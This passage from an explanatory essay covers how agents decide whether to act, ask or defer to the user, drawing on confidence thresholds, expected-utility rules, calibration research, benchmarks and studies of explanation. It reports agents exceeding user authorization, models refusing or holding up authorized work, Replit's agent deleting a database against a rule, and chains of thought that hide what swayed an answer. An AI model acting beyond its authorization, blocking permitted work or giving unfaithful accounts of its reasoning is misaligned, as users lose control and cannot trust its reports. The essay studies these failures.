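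The user sets both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and can set the do-it threshold higher for actions that are hard to reverse. Someone might choose 0.8 for accepting invitations but 0.95 for declining them, because the organizer may give the place to someone else. At a confidence of 0.92, the agent would then accept a meeting on its own but only suggest declining one. Kozierok and Maes also describe a user who lets the agent act alone only when the meeting is at least a certain time away. This leaves time to correct a mistake, which a confidence threshold can't ensure.

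The formula has a weakness when the agent is new. If every stored case has the same action, there is no d_other, and the agent sets the first part of the formula to 1. Kozierok and Maes expected the second part to keep the confidence low, since an agent in this position usually has few stored cases. That works after two close cases, when the confidence is 0.4. But after five close acceptances and nothing else, the confidence is 1.0. If a new user happened to accept five similar invitations, the agent could accept the sixth for them, whatever the threshold.

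Fleming and Cohen criticized the rule for a different reason. An agent's confidence can be low because it has seen nothing similar, or because two actions both have good support, as with the hockey message. In both cases the agent does nothing, and the user has to notice that the message is still unfiled. In the second case, asking the user a single question would show which action to take.

They proposed a third limit, the "bother threshold". When the top two scores are close, for instance within 10%, their agent estimates how useful a question would be, based on how close the scores are, how important the actions are, and how often it has interrupted the user recently. If the result is above the threshold, the agent asks. Otherwise it puts the question in a box in the corner of the screen, where the user can answer it later.

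### Tests with simulated and real users

Kozierok and Maes tested their agent on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a schedule, preferred meeting times and reasons to meet the others, mostly based on people they knew. They then wrote several months of invitations, chose responses to fit each person's character, and fed the results to the agents.

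The researchers report on seven agents, all of which came to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. They left out each agent's first five predictions because these were essentially random. An agent's progress depended on how regular the user's life was. One simulated user had unusual preferences but disliked booking weekly meetings, so the agent handled many similar separate requests and learned quickly from them.

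The researchers also twice asked the agents to find a time for the whole group to meet. Each agent rated the possible times for its own user, and the program weighted those ratings by how important the others considered that user. Both of the chosen times fit everyone's calendar. The second was inconvenient for two people, but a manual check found no better time.

These results show that the method can learn consistent habits from a few dozen examples. They are much weaker evidence about real users, because the researchers chose all the responses themselves. Maes and Kozierok expected real people's inconsistencies to slow the agents down. The researchers also illustrated suitable thresholds on plots that already showed which predictions had been wrong, whereas a user has to choose a threshold before knowing whether the next predictions will be right.

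A simulated user, unlike a real one, cannot be influenced by a suggestion. When a real user accepts a suggestion, the agent records the action as if the user had chosen it unprompted. The agent therefore becomes more confident in its suggestion even if the user clicked "yes" without reading it.

*Collaborative Interface Agents* describes a test of the same method on real mail, using about 100 messages that each of two graduate students received over three days. With the tell-me threshold at just 0.1, a new agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently offer suggestions. It made several mistakes near the end, when its user started doing something new. An inexperienced agent did better if it could consult the experienced agent of the other student, who had similar habits. The test followed one new agent for three days, so it provides little evidence about what happens over months.

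Another group, at Carnegie Mellon University, was building a calendar assistant called CAP, which predicted details such as a meeting's location, length and day of the week. It ran two learning methods in competition, a decision tree and a neural network. Kozierok and Maes say that the group's results were promising and that learning assistants often did better than hand-coded ones. They thought their own agent had an advantage because it estimated how good each prediction was, which it had to do to use its two thresholds. But predicting a meeting's details more accurately than a hand-coded program doesn't show that an agent will act alone only when it should, and neither project published an error rate for actions above a do-it threshold.

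### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Under the confidence rule, users must consider the consequences themselves when they set the thresholds. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) includes the consequences in the calculation. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation instead of choosing between them. His system, LookOut, added scheduling help to the mail and calendar program Outlook.

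When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If LookOut acted, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save.

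The decision to act depends on four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or does not, and the agent either acts or does nothing. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example, a mail agent that predicts its user is finished with a message might archive it, which the user can reverse, or delete it permanently. The utilities below are invented for illustration.

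| Outcome | Archive | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| User wants it, agent acts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| User wants it, agent does nothing | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| User does not want it, agent does nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| User does not want it, agent acts | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is p times the utility of taking a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the utility of taking an unwanted one. The expected utility of doing nothing is p times the utility of not taking a wanted action, plus (1 − p) times the utility of not taking an unwanted one. The agent should act when acting has the higher expected utility.

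The point where the two are equal depends on two differences. The benefit B is how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user wants the action. The cost C is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user does not want it. The expected utilities are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × C, which gives the threshold probability:

p* = C / (B + C)

For archiving, the benefit B is 0.1 and C is 0.2, so the agent should act when p is above 0.67. For permanent deletion, B is still 0.1, but C is 1.0 because the user cannot get the message back, and this raises the threshold to 0.91.

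Horvitz points out that the utilities change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is a bigger nuisance to someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting should rise. The window covers less of a large screen, so the threshold can fall. It should also fall when the user is in a hurry and would lose more by doing the task by hand.

### When a question is worth the interruption

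An agent can also ask the user, and Horvitz treats asking as a third option with its own utilities. Asking is usually better than taking an action the user does not want, but worse than taking one the user does want. In most cases, asking is therefore the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action falls within a middle range.

Suppose a question lowers the user's utility by 0.02, so asking has a utility of 0.98 whether or not the user wants the message gone. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.1p, which is below 0.98 when p is above 0.2. Acting is better than asking when p is above 0.9 for archiving and above 0.98 for deletion. The table also gives the results if a question lowers utility by 0.08, perhaps because the user is busy.

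| | Archive | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|
| No option to ask | Act above 0.67 | Act above 0.91 |
| A question costs 0.02 | Ask from 0.20 to 0.90, then act | Ask from 0.20 to 0.98, then act |
| A question costs 0.08 | Never ask; act above 0.67 | Ask from 0.80 to 0.92, then act |

When questions take little effort to answer, the agent should ask before archiving in many cases where it would otherwise have gone ahead. If answering becomes too burdensome, it should stop asking about archiving but keep asking about deletion. Making approval prompts quicker to read and answer therefore increases the number of cases in which the agent should ask. Sending a prompt for every trivial step makes each one more of a burden, until even the useful prompts are no longer worth the interruption.

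If the user did not answer a question from LookOut, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when it calculated that the user probably wanted help. Horvitz also recorded how long several people spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers of help to match. When it could not work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to do the rest. Horvitz recommends this kind of partial help when an agent is uncertain, because doing part of a task correctly can be more useful than guessing at the whole task and leaving the user to undo the result.

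His paper explains how LookOut made its decisions but gives no figures for how often they were right. The case for the rule is therefore mostly theoretical. If the probabilities and utilities are correct, no other choice does better on average.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two threshold probabilities directly. Lumière, an earlier Horvitz prototype, had a simpler control. *Making Agents Less Annoying* (2004) describes a "volume control" for changing how likely it had to be that the user needed help before the system offered any. The paper describes it as ironic that Microsoft's Office Assistant, which so many people found annoying, grew out of a prototype with such a control.

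Horvitz notes that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly judging utilities. If confidence were a true probability, a do-it threshold of 0.8 would mean that an unwanted action is four times as bad as a wanted one is good, and a threshold of 0.91 would mean it is about ten times as bad. Few users could assign a number to the harm of a wrongly deleted message, but many could say that they never want the agent to delete anything without asking. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of action is closer to how people think about these choices, but users still have to guess what a confidence of 0.8 means in practice.

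The two rules also depend on different assumptions. Maes and Kozierok say that their method needs repetitive behavior to learn from and is useful only where users differ from one another. Horvitz's rule can work in a new situation if someone can specify what the user might want and the value of each outcome. LookOut had to consider only whether the user wanted scheduling help, but a general-purpose agent may have to consider thousands of possible goals, with nobody to specify those values.

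### When the confidence is wrong

Both rules can fail if the agent's confidence figure is misleading. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that about nine in ten of its predictions at 0.9 are right. Suppose the mail agent is 95% confident that the user wants a message permanently deleted, but predictions like this are right only 80% of the time. The agent deletes the message because its stated confidence is above the threshold of 0.91. At the true figure of 0.8, deletion has an expected utility of 0.80 and doing nothing has 0.92, so the agent has followed the rule correctly but made the worse choice for the user.

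Besides being calibrated, an agent's confidence has to be higher for actions that succeed than for actions that fail. An agent that is 70% confident about everything and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good predictions from its bad ones.

Kozierok and Maes's formula computes confidence from distances and counts. The result is not a probability, and the formula doesn't check how often predictions at 0.92 were right. Kozierok and Maes planned to make up for this by showing users a plot of the agent's past predictions, with each one's confidence and whether it was correct. A user could then set the do-it threshold above the confidence of the wrong predictions. This is a sensible way to calibrate an agent by eye, but it works only once the agent has made enough predictions to show a clear pattern.

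The scheduling agent could compare every prediction with what its user did, but an agent built on a large language model may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether the task has succeeded, so it is unclear which steps were good. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) adds that examples are hard to collect, because each one requires a complete run of the agent and often a person to judge the result. It estimates the chance of success from the whole run, including how uncertain the model was in the early steps and how its confidence changed.

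Giving a model more tools does not necessarily help. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-gathering tools, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. It attributes this to the noisy material these tools return.

Training can make an agent's confidence a better predictor of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes experiments with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, in simulated household, text-adventure and shopping tasks. Before training, the agent's confidence at each step was barely better than chance at predicting whether the task would succeed. Researchers then trained the agent by rewarding confidence that matched the eventual outcome. When a step from a successful run was compared with a step from a failed run, the trained agent was more confident at the step from the successful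 run 68% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

Most of the improvement came from recognizing, from the first step, which tasks were too hard. The agent was much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going well. This kind of confidence can help decide whether to give an agent a task, but it is less useful for deciding which step needs the user's approval.

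### Whether language-model agents know when to ask

In many current agents, the language model itself decides whether to go ahead or check with the user. Recent tests show that models often go ahead when they should not. In the most extreme test, reported in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), researchers gave models no interpretable task and let them either act or ask what the user wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in a simulated shop. In some responses, the models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway.

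*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of ordinary requests. One task in each pair was fine to carry out. The other was identical except for a single change that gave the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused scored zero, and one that chose at random whether to act could score no more than 25%.

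The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at stopping when they should, which is a reason not to assume that greater capability will solve the problem by itself. The tests date from the first half of 2026, so they do not cover the newest models.

Some agents recognized a problem only when it was too late. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and accurately reports that the rebooking failed, but the user now has no flight. The agent's confidence has to be checked before the first irreversible step, because a check at the end of the task comes after the flight is already canceled.

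*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examines what makes a model ask before acting. The test has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. In 48 pairs of scenarios, only one feature is meant to differ, such as whether the agent moves a file to the Trash or deletes it permanently.

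Whether the user had requested the action had the largest effect on the ten models. When the instruction no longer covered the action, they chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making the action irreversible had a smaller effect, from 17 to 63 points depending on the model, and the effect of raising the stakes ranged from 0 to 65 points. Under Horvitz's rule, both changes should matter a great deal. But 13 of the 24 pairs testing these two features also changed something else. In the pairs without this problem, the effect of higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The differences between models are therefore better established than the exact figures.

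The wording of the question also affected how often the models chose to act. Pochampally posed the same decisions in five equivalent formats and found that this rate varied by only 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 but by more than 52 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model. Any threshold based on GPT-OSS-20B's answers would therefore be unstable.

Most worryingly, all ten models paused to ask less often when they had to carry out the tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may be harmless, since a model that chooses its own action can pick a safer one that needs no permission. Even so, a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do will probably overestimate how often it checks with its user.

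Other studies that Pochampally cites found both unauthorized actions and unnecessary holdups. In AuthorizationBench, agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they had asked first. In SteerBench-Work, models judging a proposed action were far more likely to hold up authorized work than to let unsafe work through.

The right decision is also hard to determine. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer-science students, were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When an instruction did not cover the action, most of the models almost always refused to go ahead, but the annotators voted to act about half the time. People want to delegate different amounts, so a model trained to match the average answer would still ask some users too often and others too rarely.

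Models did much better when they were told the rule. Pochampally gave three models cases where a written policy determined the correct decision, and they scored between 97.3% and 100%. This suggests that users should still set explicit limits for different kinds of action, as they did for Maes's agents, instead of relying on a model to infer them.

A written rule is still weaker than a threshold because a model can break the rule, as Replit's agent did when it deleted the database. In the scheduling agent, ordinary program code compared the confidence with the do-it threshold, and the prediction could not change how the code did this. A developer can do the same for a language-model agent by having separate software hold back deletions, payments or messages until the user approves them, however confident the model is.

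## Explaining a suggestion

An agent explains a suggestion by giving the basis for it in terms the user can check. Suppose a mail agent suggests filing a supplier's message in the Accounts folder because of who sent it. The explanation should name the sender, so that the user can check where earlier messages from that sender went. A printout of the program's internal numbers would also give the basis for the suggestion, but few users could make use of the printout.

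Agents show users several other kinds of message that are easy to mistake for explanations:

- A justification made up afterwards gives a reason that would support the suggestion, whether or not the agent used it. "Quotes are financial documents" is a good reason to choose Accounts, but an agent that only compares senders never considered it.
- A confidence figure, such as "92% sure", gives the strength of a prediction without its grounds.
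- A progress report, such as "31 of 80 messages filed", describes what the agent is doing.
- A general account, such as "this agent learns from how you file your mail", applies equally to every suggestion the agent makes.

All of these except the first help the user. Norman (1997) argued in *How Might People Interact with Agents* that people need an accurate general picture of what an agent does for them, partly so that they don't expect too much of it. But someone with a perfect general picture of the mail agent still wouldn't know why it chose Accounts for this message.

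### Four ways to explain the same suggestion

Maes and Kozierok's agents explained a suggestion by pointing to a similar past situation in which the user had taken the same action. The agents could do this because they kept the individual cases they had learned from. Maes and Kozierok thought users would find their own past actions familiar, and so would not have to learn a more abstract language to understand the agent.

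The table shows how an agent might explain its suggestion to file a supplier's message, titled "Revised quote", in Accounts.

| Type of explanation | What the user might see | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| By example | "You moved 'Quote for March' and 'Updated quote' to Accounts. This message has the same sender and a similar title." | Whether the earlier messages really are similar |
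| Why | "The sender and the word 'quote' both count towards Accounts." | Whether these are good reasons |
| Why not | "Projects scored lower because the message doesn't name a project." | Whether the agent has missed something |
| Plan shown beforehand | "1. Find this supplier's unfiled messages. 2. Move quotes and invoices to Accounts. 3. Leave the rest in the inbox." | Whether the user wants these steps |

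Unlike the others, the plan describes what the agent will do and leaves out most of the reasons. Its advantage is that the user can object before the agent moves anything.

Explanations by example can be accurate but one-sided. If three of the five nearest cases support a suggestion and two oppose it, an agent that shows only the supporting ones makes its suggestion look better supported than it is. The examples also don't show how much each feature counted. A user who sees two earlier quotes from the same supplier can't tell whether the agent relied mainly on the sender or the title, and may be surprised when it files the supplier's party invitation in Accounts too.

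### How explanation is supposed to give control

The argument that explanations keep users in control has four premises:

1. The explanation is true to the grounds the agent actually used.
2. The user understands it.
3. It helps the user tell good suggestions from bad ones.
4. The user can correct the agent through it.

If all four hold, users know why the agent is about to act, can refuse when its reasons are bad, and can change what it does next time. But any of them can fail while the others hold. For example, an explanation can be clear but false, or a user may understand a true explanation and still accept bad advice.

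### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If a program is simple enough, its explanations can come straight from its calculations. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built such a program, a mail sorter called EluciDebug, and describe it in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They wanted its explanations to be sound, meaning that everything in them is true of the underlying model, and complete, meaning that they leave out nothing important. An explanation that described a neural network as a decision tree would be unsound, because it would describe a different model, and one that listed only the ten most informative words from a model that uses 10,000 would be incomplete.

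They chose a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. With two folders, Hockey and Baseball, its calculation amounts to:

odds of Hockey = (messages in Hockey ÷ messages in Baseball) × the product, for every word in the message, of (probability of the word in Hockey ÷ probability of the word in Baseball)

Suppose each folder holds five messages, and a new message contains two words that the classifier uses. "Stanley" is four times as likely in Hockey, and "player" is equally likely in both. The odds are 1 × 4 × 1, or 4 to 1, so the classifier gives Hockey a probability of 80%. EluciDebug's explanation displays these quantities. It shows each word in the color of the folder where it is more likely, in larger type if the evidence is stronger. Below the words, a bar chart compares the folders' sizes, and a final line gives the classifier's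 confidence.

A language-model agent can write a fluent explanation of anything it does, but the explanation is also model output and is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the suggestion. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

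The evaluation group METR was more optimistic in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It found that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the chain of thought nearly always revealed the hint. This is reassuring about long, difficult tasks, but less so about a mail agent's suggestions, because a sender's name can sway a model without any written reasoning.

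*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined whether each step in a model's chain of thought affects its answer. It tested 16 models on tasks that included judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school math problems. It counted a step as necessary if the answer depended on it. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. Writing out more reasoning did not always make the steps matter more. On the sentiment task, Grok-4's steps mattered less when it used its reasoning mode.

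A step in a model's written reasoning may be true even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer. For example, a model can probably recognize a glowing review without writing out any reasoning, as a person can, and then list accurate reasons for its judgment. But the user can't tell from the text which of those reasons the answer depended on.

Users may not see the chain of thought, because many products show only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about how the chain of thought and the answer differ in reasoning models that anyone can download. If a user later asks the agent why it did something, the model writes a new explanation, which may be only a plausible justification.

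Developers can reduce the problem by having ordinary software record which messages the agent opened, which rules it looked up and which tools it used. The record could confirm that the agent read two earlier quotes before it chose Accounts, but it would not show how much the quotes influenced the choice.

### What users understand and what they ask for

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared types of explanation in a controlled study with more than 200 participants. They showed participants examples of a program's decisions, each with an automatically generated explanation, and then tested participants' understanding of the program. Explanations of why the program had done something led to better understanding and more trust, while explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower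 understanding, although participants still performed adequately.

That result is awkward for designers, because people are most likely to want an explanation when a program does something unexpected, and "why not" is then the natural question. One possible reason for the result is that a "why not" explanation takes more effort to understand, because the reader has to work out what would have led to an outcome that never happened.

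Kulesza and colleagues tested people's understanding after they had used the program for a real task. They recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program had ten labeled messages to learn from, five about hockey and five about baseball, and 1,185 unsorted messages. Forty participants used the full version of EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labeling messages.

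Afterwards, the researchers gave everyone a few messages about swimming and tennis and asked how a program that had learned only from these would sort 12 others, and why. They graded only the reasons, because people might have guessed the predictions. The group that had used explanations scored 52% higher. These participants got 14.1 out of 16 points on questions about words, and they recognized that the program would use even words with no obvious connection to a topic. However, only they had a list of the program's important words in front of them during this test, so some of their advantage may have come from reading it.

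Most office agents are harder to explain than a two-folder mail sorter. CALO, an adaptive assistant that learned from its user and helped organize office work, combined components from 22 organizations. It could draw conclusions from hand-written knowledge, things it had learned, or its procedures for carrying out tasks. In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied CALO's test users and identified eight themes that affected their trust in it. Users wanted to know how CALO worked and where its information had come from, and to be able to verify what it had done by itself. Glass and colleagues concluded that explanations could address most of the users' concerns.

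This is good evidence that users of a complex agent want explanations that cover sources as well as reasons, but it doesn't show that explanations would improve their decisions. Users can also trust an agent more than they should.

### When an explanation makes bad advice convincing

An explanation should make people more willing to accept good suggestions and less willing to accept bad ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 participants and found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

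In earlier experiments, people often made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the system in these experiments was more accurate than the people using it. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from a system that was right 87% of the time. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the system more often will improve their results, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

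Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of either beers or books were positive or negative, and others answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI's advice was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the test questions. One group worked alone, another saw the system's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported an answer. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument. Participants found out after each answer whether it was right, and they earned more for accuracy.

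The system's advice helped in every task, but adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of them. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong. The second effect is overreliance, because many of the people who accepted the wrong answers could have noticed the mistakes.

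On the book reviews, explaining the system's answer improved participants' accuracy by about 5% when the system was wrong. Most of the system's mistakes there were easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to be more careful.

Better-written explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing phrases from the reviews by hand, but people who saw these did not do significantly better than people who saw phrases chosen by software. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of people with the handpicked phrases found the system helpful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its answer and confidence. As with the placebo controls in social media feeds, satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a feature works.

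Participants' comments suggest why the explanations did so little to expose mistakes. Only 5% mentioned using them to check the system's reasoning, while 9% used the highlights to read faster. Someone who stops at a highlighted compliment in the first sentence can easily miss a complaint at the end.

A plan might be easier to check than highlighted words, since it lists what the agent is going to do. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a daily assistant for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The assistant was based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those in 2026 agents. Its plan was flawed in three of the tasks and correct in the other three. One group could not change the plan or the actions. The other groups could edit the plan, approve or change each action, or do both.

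He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one, so reading a plan hardly helped them tell whether it was flawed. The researchers think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for.

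One of the flawed plans was for two currency exchanges. It put both in a single step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of the exchanges. Nobody who was unable to edit the plan got the right result, and in the two groups that could edit it, only 10% and 13% did. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the rule was specific to this assistant, and people may be better at spotting mistakes they can recognize from everyday life.

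Even when the plan was high-quality, the assistant carried it out incorrectly in 235 of 717 cases. When planning a trip to Japan, for example, it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When the assistant carried out the plan automatically, 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result, compared with 22% to 23% when they could check each action.

The experiment shows that a user can read and approve a plan and still have little idea whether it will work. Because every group saw a plan, the experiment can't show whether seeing one made people more or less trusting.

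### Correcting an agent through its reasons

Explanations are more useful if users can correct a bad reason. In EluciDebug, users can edit the list of important words that explains a prediction. They can add or remove words, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less in either folder. They can also undo any number of changes, and arrows show how each change affected the program's predictions and confidence.

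The bars work by changing one number in the classifier's calculation:

probability of a word in a folder = (p + F) ÷ (the sum of p and F for all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's messages. p is normally 1 and prevents a word that has not yet appeared from having a probability of zero. When the user drags a bar up, the program increases p, as if the word had occurred more often.

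Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur a total of 90 times in the Hockey folder. A word that occurs once has a probability of (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 90), or 2%. If the user raises the word's p from 1 to 5, its probability becomes (5 + 1) ÷ (14 + 90), or about 5.8%. The program adjusts p as the folder grows so that new messages don't outweigh the user's correction.

In Kulesza and colleagues' experiment, people with these controls added 34.5 words on average, removed 8.2 and made 18.3 adjustments. They labeled 47 messages, while people without the controls labeled 182. The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found. A perfect score is 1. The group with explanations and controls finished with 0.85 and the other group with 0.77. Each correction by the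 first group improved the score about twice as much as a correction by the second.

However, plain labeling did better in one comparison. EluciDebug started with only ten words, and without the controls it never used more than ten at a time. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labeled messages, the group without explanations scored 0.94 and the group with them scored 0.87. The group without explanations did better because it had labeled almost four times as many messages. At equal numbers of corrections, it never scored higher than the other group.

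Correcting reasons is therefore most useful when there are few examples, as with a folder for a new project. If the user can quickly label a couple of hundred messages, the program may learn more from those labels. The controls may also distract people from labeling, since three of the participants who had them labeled no messages.

Maes and Kozierok's agents also let users correct the reasons behind a suggestion. The scheduling agent kept ratings of how important its user considered particular people and topics. After a wrong suggestion, it asked whether one of these ratings had caused the mistake and, if so, adjusted it. Users could also teach the mail agent by creating an imaginary message, filling in only the sender, and dragging it into a folder. The agent would then apply this example to any message from that person.

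Language-model agents rarely have such a direct connection between a stated reason and later behavior. If a user tells the agent to ignore the sender when filing mail, the model may well do so, but the correction may not change anything if the sender was never the real reason for its choice. Even if it was, the model can still fail to follow a typed instruction, as Replit's agent did.

### Reducing overreliance and what it costs

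Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by changing the explanation according to the system's confidence. When confidence was above a threshold (89.2% for the beer reviews), the system explained only its own answer. When it was below, the system also highlighted the evidence for the alternative. This was sensible because seven of the system's eight mistakes were below the threshold.

People agreed with the system less often when it was uncertain, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A warning that the system may be wrong doesn't give people the right answer. The method also gives no warning of mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

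Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such designs, including one that asked people to decide for themselves first. These reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Bansal and colleagues also suggest showing a system's answer only after the user has given one, but note that this loses some of the speed that makes the system worth using. The loss would be greater with an agent, because a user who does the whole task first has not delegated anything.

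He and colleagues found that people who could edit the assistant's plans reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plans. They also sometimes made correct plans worse. When the task was to set and change alarms, 89% to 95% of people got the right result with the original plan, but only 75% to 82% did if they could edit it. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed and doubted that people needed to see them as long as the job got done.

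He and colleagues propose that the agent first simulate the whole task and show the user both the plan and the outcome, so the user can decide whether to step in. This would have exposed the missing currency exchange more clearly than the plan did, but it works only for tasks the agent can simulate.

Norman expected new users to want to know everything an agent did, but to find complete reports annoying once they trusted it. He recommended letting users reduce the reports while keeping the full details available. He compared this with bank statements, which many people like to be able to check even though they seldom find an error.

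Users can easily cut back on reports, but a user who has stopped reading them is less likely to notice a mistake. Designers can save the more demanding checks for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. A mail agent could keep its reasons for filing a newsletter one click away. Before paying an invoice, it could ask the user to enter the amount and recipient, and only then show the payment it had prepared.

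## Pausing, stopping, undoing and resuming

Some mistakes get past explanations and approval prompts, and users also change their minds once a task has begun. They then need ways to halt the agent, repair what it has done and let it carry on. Five controls serve these purposes:

- A pause halts the agent and keeps the state of the task so that work can continue later.
- A stop ends the task, and whatever the agent has already done stays done.
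- Undo reverses the effect of an action the agent has taken.
- In a takeover, the user does the agent's task directly while the agent stands aside.
- To resume is to continue a halted task from its saved state.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems. It groups pausing and stopping as interruption and treats takeover as a further step.

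A product can support pausing, stopping, undoing, resuming or taking over without supporting the other four. Suppose an agent is booking a trip. If the agent loses track of what it has booked when the user closes the window, she has stopped it but can't pause it that way. She may be able to pause an agent but not undo its work, because pausing it doesn't refund a ticket. She can undo one booking by phoning the hotel while the agent works on the rest. If she books a room herself without pausing the agent, she has taken over but may end up with two rooms. An agent can also resume without anyone having paused it, such as after a crash, if it had saved its state.

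### A trip paused halfway

Suppose the trip takes six steps, and the user pauses the agent after the third. The prices and conditions here are invented.

| Step | State at the pause | Can the user get back to where she was? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare flights and hotels | Done | Reversible: nothing has changed |
| 2. Pay $400 for a flight | Done | Repairable at a cost: the airline keeps $60 |
| 3. Hold a hotel room until 6 p.m. tomorrow | Done | Reversible: releasing the room is free |
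| 4. Pay $300 for the room | Not started | Final: the rate is non-refundable |
| 5. Add the trip to the calendar | Not started | Reversible: the agent can delete the entry |
| 6. Email the itinerary to a client | Not started | Repairable at a cost: a second email can correct the first |

Giving up the trip at this point costs $60. After step 4 it would cost $360, so a pause is most valuable just before that step. The labels depend on the terms of each booking. A flexible ticket would make step 2 reversible, and a refundable room would do the same for step 4. A developer therefore can't give "book a hotel" a fixed label, and the agent has to read the terms before it pays.

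Pausing an agent while it books a hotel room doesn't extend the hotel's deadline, so the room may be gone if the user comes back two days later. An agent that pauses should therefore show the user any deadline that still applies.

### Where to halt and what to save

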